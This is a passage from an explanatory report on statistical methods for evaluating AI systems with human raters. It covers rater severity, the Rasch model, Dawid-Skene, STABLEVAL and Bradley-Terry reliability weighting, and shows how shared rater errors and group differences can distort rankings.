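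Riley's raters were also trained professionals doing familiar work with detailed guidelines, whereas people who label comments for toxicity are more likely to disagree because of their own experiences and beliefs. A study of offensiveness may be meant to measure those disagreements. Collecting one rating per text is usually best for choosing the chatbot with the highest average rating, but estimating what share of readers would find each answer offensive requires many ratings per answer.

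Both the 2024 and 2025 simulations treated every rating as though it came from a different person. In real studies, most people rate many items, and each person's habits affect all of their ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings, drawing items and raters at random, with repeats, to create new datasets.

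One of their sources was a collection of comments rated in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. The researchers resampled it in two ways, either drawing new raters for each comment, which ignores the batches, or keeping the same raters throughout each batch. In both cases, the test had to detect that a model was worse after the researchers had randomly altered 30% of its labels.

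When the method ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough for a significant result on seven of the eight measures. When it kept the raters together, three of those seven needed 1,000 ratings and the other four needed 2,500. Those four included accuracy, which is the share of comments on which a model matched the majority vote. Their fivefold increase is approximate and could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold, because the researchers didn't test any numbers of ratings between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500.

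Ignoring the fact that the same people rated many conversations also made p-values too small on a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when new raters were drawn for every conversation and 0.045 when the same raters were kept throughout. When the researchers altered only 20% of the labels, a significant result for accuracy took 25,000 ratings with new raters for every conversation, while 50,000 were not enough with the same raters throughout.

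Pandita and colleagues conclude that dataset creators should seriously consider collecting more ratings per item. Their results for the batches of comments support this only for some measures. For accuracy, one rating per comment gave the lowest p-value with both methods, which fits the earlier advice to use more items when the goal is to match a majority vote. These comments also provide little evidence about large panels, because each had only about five real raters, so a simulated panel of 40 repeated the same few people many times.

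### Several translations on one screen

If one rater is going to judge several systems' translations of a document, showing them together may be faster. In the *Contrastive ESA* experiment, translators took an average of 77.8 seconds per segment with one translation on the screen, 55.4 with two, 53.7 with three, and 59.3 with four. Part of the saving probably comes from reading the source text only once.

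Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time needed by 31%. The translators they asked gave limits ranging from two to four.

They also report better ratings with three translations on the screen, but the evidence is mixed. Two translators' scores for the same translation were 3 points closer on average than when each translation appeared alone, but the translators were no more consistent with their own earlier scores. They also marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 instead of 1.9). They may have missed some errors, or seeing the alternatives may have persuaded them that some faults weren't worth marking.

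Showing translations together could also be unfair to a system that often appears beside a very good one. In the experiment, a stronger neighbor lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average, but the top two systems were less than a point apart. The researchers chose the translations on each screen at random, so no system should have had consistently stronger neighbors.

The time saved is best spent on more raters. In the six-rater example, a 31% saving would leave time for about 870 rated pairs instead of 600. If the same six people rated the extra pairs, the variance would fall from 0.0092 to 0.0084. If nine people shared the 870 pairs, each would rate about as many as each of the original six did, and the variance would fall to 0.0062. This doesn't count the effort of finding and training the new raters.

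### Choosing informative items

Researchers can also save money by choosing items that are likely to show a difference between systems. If every system translates a sentence the same way, rating those translations can't help rank the systems. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested several selection methods on translations from the 2023 WMT competition and on news summaries. They compared the system ranking from each selection with the ranking from all the human ratings.

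The best method for choosing which translation items people should rate used an automatic metric to find items on which the systems ranked in nearly the same order as over the whole test set. It needed 71% as many items as random selection to match the full human ranking equally well. Choosing the items on which the systems' translations differed most doesn't require a metric, and it needed 77% as many. For summaries, the two methods needed 71% and 89%.

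Choosing the hardest items saved less on the translation data, and hard items tend to take longer to rate. It can also be unfair to one of the competing systems if researchers judge difficulty by how badly that system does, because they will then choose items that are especially hard for it.

Methods that use a metric to choose items depend on the metric's quality. Choosing items with older metrics that mostly count matching words or letters worked no better than choosing them at random. Even a good metric may miss certain errors, and if one system makes those errors often, raters may never see the items that reveal them. Researchers could guard against this by choosing some items at random and checking whether the systems rank in the same order on them.

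## Correcting for rater differences after the ratings are in

Researchers can estimate how their raters differed and adjust the ranking of systems even when it is too late to recruit more raters or divide the texts more evenly among them. Some statistical models estimate how severe each rater was. Others estimate how often each rater was right and give more weight to the more reliable raters.

### The many-facet Rasch model

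A z-score subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores, which is only fair if all the raters had texts of similar quality. It also assumes that a strict rater lowers every score by the same number of points, but a score of 1 can't be lowered by two points if 1 is the bottom of the scale.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids both problems by describing the chance of each score. For a score k and the next lower score, k − 1:

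log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = system quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of k against k − 1, so 0 means that the two scores are equally likely. Criterion difficulty is higher for a quality on which raters seldom give high scores. Severity is positive for a strict rater here, because the formula subtracts it. The threshold allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others, so getting from 4 to 5 can take more than getting from 2 to 3. (Researchers can also give each text its own quality and then average over a system's texts.)

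Suppose a system's quality is 1.0, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2, and the threshold for a 4 is 0.3. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. The strict rater would reach those odds only for a system with a quality of 2.0. Software searches for the values that make all the recorded scores most probable, so a 4 from the strict rater is evidence of higher quality than a 4 from the lenient one.

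### Why raters have to overlap

This, like a comparison of plain averages, only works if the raters have judged some of the same material. In the cheaper version of the four-rater example, rater 2 judged only system A and rater 4 judged only system B, so we can't tell from their scores alone whether B is better or rater 4 is more lenient.

Raters 1 and 3 judged both systems, so their ratings link the two. In plain points instead of log-odds, rater 1 preferred A by 0.6 and rater 3 preferred B by 0.8, so the estimated gap is their average, 0.1 in B's favor. The model can attribute the rest of the difference between raters 2 and 4 to severity. B's lead shrinks from 0.73 points in the raw averages to 0.1.

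The correction removes most of the error, but A led by 0.125 when all four raters judged both systems. Raters 2 and 4 preferred A, and the correction can't recover those preferences from their scores for only one system.

Raters can also be linked indirectly. If raters 1 and 2 share some texts, and raters 2 and 3 share others, the model can compare raters 1 and 3. A small set of shared texts can connect a very large pool of raters. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. Its scale was built on 70 comments that each had more than 200 ratings.

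### A case where correction changed the order

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the Rasch model to an OpenAI dataset of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria, each from 1 to 7. The sources were 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

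By raw average, T5 ranked first among the programs, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. A Rasch-type statistical model with no rater terms moved the human-feedback model up to second among the programs. Adding a severity and a set of thresholds for each rater changed the order more, in favor of models trained with human feedback. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the raters who scored one of these models were severe and tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

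They conclude that raw averages could lead developers to choose the wrong system. That is possible, but this case is weak evidence that differences in rater severity changed the ranking. The second- and third-place systems had already swapped places before the model included any rater terms. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so differences in severity should have largely cancelled out in the raw averages.

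A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system, because they couldn't estimate a single model of all the systems. Each model has its own zero point, so comparing results across systems requires an extra assumption, for example that the raters were equally severe on average toward every system. Separate models also let a rater's severity differ between systems, so a rater's low opinion of one system looks like strictness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept.

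### What the Rasch model can reveal about raters

Even when the corrected ranking is uncertain, the model can show how people use a scale. Raters who avoid extreme scores have widely spaced thresholds, because only a large difference in quality moves them from the middle. Rater 10, who stood out most in the OpenAI data, was both severe and reluctant to give extreme scores. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated how harmful claims about animal health could be. Their thresholds differed substantially but systematically, which suggests that they used the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently.

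The thresholds can also show that a scale has too many steps. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate hateful comments, some thresholds were in the wrong order, so a higher answer required less hatefulness than the one below it. This happened for a question about violence even though the models agreed well on it (alpha = 0.758). The usual remedy is to merge neighboring answers.

The model doesn't remove a rater's leaning toward one system. Researchers can add a term for each combination of rater and system, but in the full four-rater table these leanings would be measured relative to the group's average, so they would add up to zero. Subtracting them would therefore leave A's lead at 0.125.

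### Weighing raters by reliability

When raters give verdicts such as "correct" or "wrong", researchers can ask how much each verdict should count. Suppose we initially think a text is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Two raters who are right 60% of the time then call it correct, and a third who is right 90% of the time calls it wrong.

If the text is correct, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. If half of all the texts are correct, the probability that this one is correct is therefore 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20, although the majority called it correct. If 80% of all the texts were correct, the same verdicts would give a probability of 0.50.

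Researchers usually don't know how accurate their raters are. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates the raters' accuracy and the correct answers together:

1. Take the majority's verdict on each text as a first guess.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with those guesses to estimate how often the rater is right.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each text is correct, as in the example.
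4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the method counts each text fractionally in the raters' records. The text in the example has a 0.20 probability of being correct, so it adds 0.8 of a right answer to the third rater's record and 0.2 to each of the others'. The method also updates its estimate of the share of texts that are correct, which sets the starting odds for the next round.

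Dawid-Skene gives each rater separate error rates for correct and wrong texts, so it can account for severity. A strict rater might accept 60% of correct texts and only 5% of wrong ones. Acceptance by this rater is strong evidence that a text is correct, because it is 12 times as likely for a correct text as for a wrong one. Rejection is weaker evidence that a text is wrong, because the rater rejects 95% of wrong texts but also 40% of correct ones, a ratio of about 2.4.

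Dawid-Skene can help a lot when raters tend to make one kind of mistake. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with three labels per item, in which raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

### STABLEVAL

Bonagiri and colleagues use almost the same loop in their STABLEVAL method, but they don't choose a single verdict at the end. They keep the probability of each quality level and turn it into partial credit:

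credit = sum over levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

Suppose a text has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, 0.3 of being partly correct and 0.6 of being correct. These levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, so the text's credit is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. Choosing the most likely level would give it full credit. A system's score is the average credit of its texts.

STABLEVAL's partial credit should make rankings steadier. If removing one rater lowers a text's probability of being correct from 0.51 to 0.49, a method that picks the more likely verdict changes the text's mark from 1 to 0, while STABLEVAL lowers its credit by only 0.02.

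Bonagiri and colleagues compared three methods on the four datasets from their study of ranking stability. The table shows the standard deviation of a system's rank when they resampled the raters, so lower numbers are steadier:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| QAGS (news summaries) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (chatbot conversations) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
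| MSLR (medical summaries) | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was steadiest on MT-Bench, where raters disagreed most, but all three methods put the six systems in the same order when they used every rater. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by only 0.007 under STABLEVAL, and counting ties as wins put GPT-3.5 first. The leader depended more on how the researchers coded ties than on which method they used.

STABLEVAL could not improve on majority voting for the two datasets with high agreement, where the ranking never changed. On the medical summaries, its ranking was slightly less stable than majority voting's, and it placed five of the six systems differently. That dataset has only two raters, so no third rating can help settle their disagreements.

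Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true answers. These are some of the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| Simulated setting | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per text | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per text | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per text | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% of raters adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

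Dawid-Skene had the lowest error in every setting tested in the STABLEVAL paper. The paper says that STABLEVAL consistently beat majority voting, but it did worse with three labels per text, a common number in real studies. The paper also argues that stable rankings and accurate labels are different goals. That is true in principle, but in the simulations that varied the number of labels, Dawid-Skene's rankings were as stable as STABLEVAL's to three decimal places. The evidence for partial credit therefore comes mainly from MT-Bench.

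STABLEVAL's confidence intervals come from resampling the texts, so, like Chatbot Arena's, they don't account for a different group of raters.

### Reliability in preference votes

The Bradley-Terry model can include reliability too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter an ability that multiplies the gap between two systems:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × (s_A − s_B)))

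An ability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If A is stronger by 1, an ability of 2 raises the chance of a vote for A from about 73% to 88%. An ability of 0 means guessing. A voter with a negative ability prefers the weaker system more often than not. (*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes an earlier method, Crowd-BT, that also estimates each judge's reliability.)

Reversing the sign of every strength and every ability leaves all the predicted votes the same, so the votes alone can't determine whether a ranking or its reverse is correct. When Liu and colleagues ran their method five times without a further condition, two runs apparently gave one order and three gave the opposite. They solved the problem by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters judge responsibly.

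Allowing for voters' ability improved predictions on real Chatbot Arena votes only slightly, raising the chance of ranking a random win above a random loss from 0.750 to 0.758. It helped more when the researchers corrupted some voters' choices, for instance by swapping winners and losers. The ranking then changed only about 30% as much as it did with the standard method, and nearly all the corrupted voters received negative abilities.

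The model can also give negative abilities to people with unusual tastes. If rater 3 in the four-rater example kept voting for B while the others voted for A, the model would probably give rater 3 a negative ability. Each of rater 3's votes for B would then raise A's estimated strength. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding such voters and paying people according to their estimated ability. Paying by ability could make the problem worse, since voters would have a reason to guess what others will choose.

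### When raters share a mistake

Both Dawid-Skene and the voting model estimate how reliable raters are from how well they agree with other raters. This works if raters make mistakes independently, because their wrong answers will often differ, but it fails if they tend to make the same mistake, such as trusting a text because it is fluent.

Imagine that two crowd workers and an expert check 100 texts. The crowd workers call every fluent text correct and every awkward one wrong, and the expert is always right:

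| Texts | Number | Crowd workers | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and correct | 40 | correct | correct |
| Fluent and wrong | 20 | correct | wrong |
| Awkward and correct | 20 | wrong | correct |
| Awkward and wrong | 20 | wrong | wrong |

Each crowd worker rates 60 texts correctly. Dawid-Skene starts from the majority rating, which always matches the crowd workers' ratings, so it estimates that they are right 100% of the time and the expert 60% of the time. The next round gives the same result, because the two crowd workers, whom it now treats as perfect, always agree. A system that writes fluent but wrong texts would get full credit for them, and STABLEVAL would report almost no uncertainty.

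*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. When models agree on a false claim, Dawid-Skene can count their agreement as evidence that the claim is true, so it can underestimate how often two models are wrong together.

Assuming independence can produce wrong probabilities even when researchers know each rater's true accuracy. In the first example, suppose the two 60% raters always give the same verdict. The second vote then adds no information, so the text's probability of being correct is 0.14 instead of 0.20.

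Agreement between raters can sometimes identify the experts among them, even when experts are in the minority. In *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019) studied difficult multiple-choice questions, where people who don't know the answer may scatter over several options while experts settle on the same one. With five options, two experts who are each right 80% of the time agree on 65% of questions, while two people guessing at random agree on 20%. Kawase and colleagues looked for a group whose members agreed with each other unusually often and gave only that group a vote.

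On 36 medical questions answered by 45 crowd workers, restricting the vote to the supposed experts raised the accuracy of majority voting from 67% to 97%. GLAD, a reliability model that also estimates the difficulty of each question, reached 69%. But on English questions, the same restriction lowered the accuracy of majority voting from 47% to 40%.

The method is less promising when raters choose the better of two texts. With only two options, the experts would agree 68% of the time and the guessers 50%, so the groups are harder to tell apart. Raters who share a preference for long answers would also agree with each other and could be mistaken for experts. The method also needs more than one expert, because it identifies experts by their agreement with each other.

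### Too few ratings, or no single right answer

A model that estimates a rater's reliability from only three judgments may give too much weight to raters who were merely lucky. Correcting for individual voters on a public site can therefore mean excluding most of them. Liu and colleagues had a dataset of 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 voters and 4,321 votes remained after they excluded voters with fewer than 50 votes.

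STABLEVAL and many other methods pull each rater's estimates toward a standard value until there is enough data. This prevents extreme results, but it also means little correction for raters who have given few ratings.

Differences in taste remain a problem even with a lot of data. Dawid-Skene assumes that each text has one true label, and the basic Rasch model assumes that all raters are measuring the same quality. If 55% of readers prefer detailed answers and 45% prefer short ones, a reliability model may treat the second group as less accurate. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes differences in preference from differences in reliability, but researchers often can't tell the two apart from votes alone.

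Quality may vary continuously, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid-Skene is the wrong model if it does. Researchers who use it on scores from 1 to 5 assume that every text has one of only five levels of quality.

### Using trusted reference labels

Researchers can avoid relying on agreement by finding out the right answer for some of the texts. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) describes how to use control questions, like GENIE's hidden tests, to weight each worker's votes. In the example with 100 texts, a careful check of 50 random ones would show that the crowd workers judged about 30 of them correctly and the expert judged all 50 correctly.

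Researchers should choose at random which texts the experts check. If all the raters share a bias, their mistakes are in the texts on which they agree, so experts who check only the disputed texts to save money will miss them. The experts who write the reference labels must also be free of that bias, and for a matter of taste there may be no right label.

A small reference set gives only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. If a rater gets 15 of 25 reference texts right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. Reference labels can also lose their influence during estimation. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for Dawid-Skene. This is better than starting from the majority vote, but later rounds can still drift toward the answers the raters agree on. Keeping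 the reference answers fixed in every round would protect better against this drift.

Correcting for severity may take relatively few human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored school essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the models' severity differed by as much as 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Calibrating the models against 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. Calibration didn't remove the models' disagreements about particular essays. Similarly, correcting for a strict rater's severity doesn't change which system that rater prefers.

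### Ranking systems separately for each group

If raters belong to known groups, researchers can calculate a ranking for each group before combining them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of group can matter. The study fitted a Rasch model to the scores that three experts and five crowd workers gave 1,600 news summaries, then compared the resulting quality estimates with those from seven language models. The rank correlation was 0.408 with all eight people and 0.688 with the experts alone.

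This suggests that the two groups differed in more than severity, which the Rasch model had already taken into account. The crowd workers may have valued different things, or their scores may have been much noisier. In either case, a single pooled result would hide the difference. None of this proves that the experts were right, since the language models may share some of their preferences.

With separate results for each group, researchers can also correct for a group that cast too large a share of the votes. In the earlier example of two groups of voters, system A's share fell from 55% to 46% when the group that preferred B cast most of the votes. If users are split evenly between the groups, weighting each group's result by one half restores the 55%. Researchers can make this correction without assuming that either group is wrong, but they need to know which group each voter belongs to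 and what share of users each group makes up.

Researchers don't always know the relevant groups in advance. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues treat disagreement as a difference in viewpoint, and use a model related to Rasch's that gives each text several hidden traits instead of one. Such models need more ratings per person than a simple severity correction because they estimate more about each rater. They also can't add the views of people who never took part.
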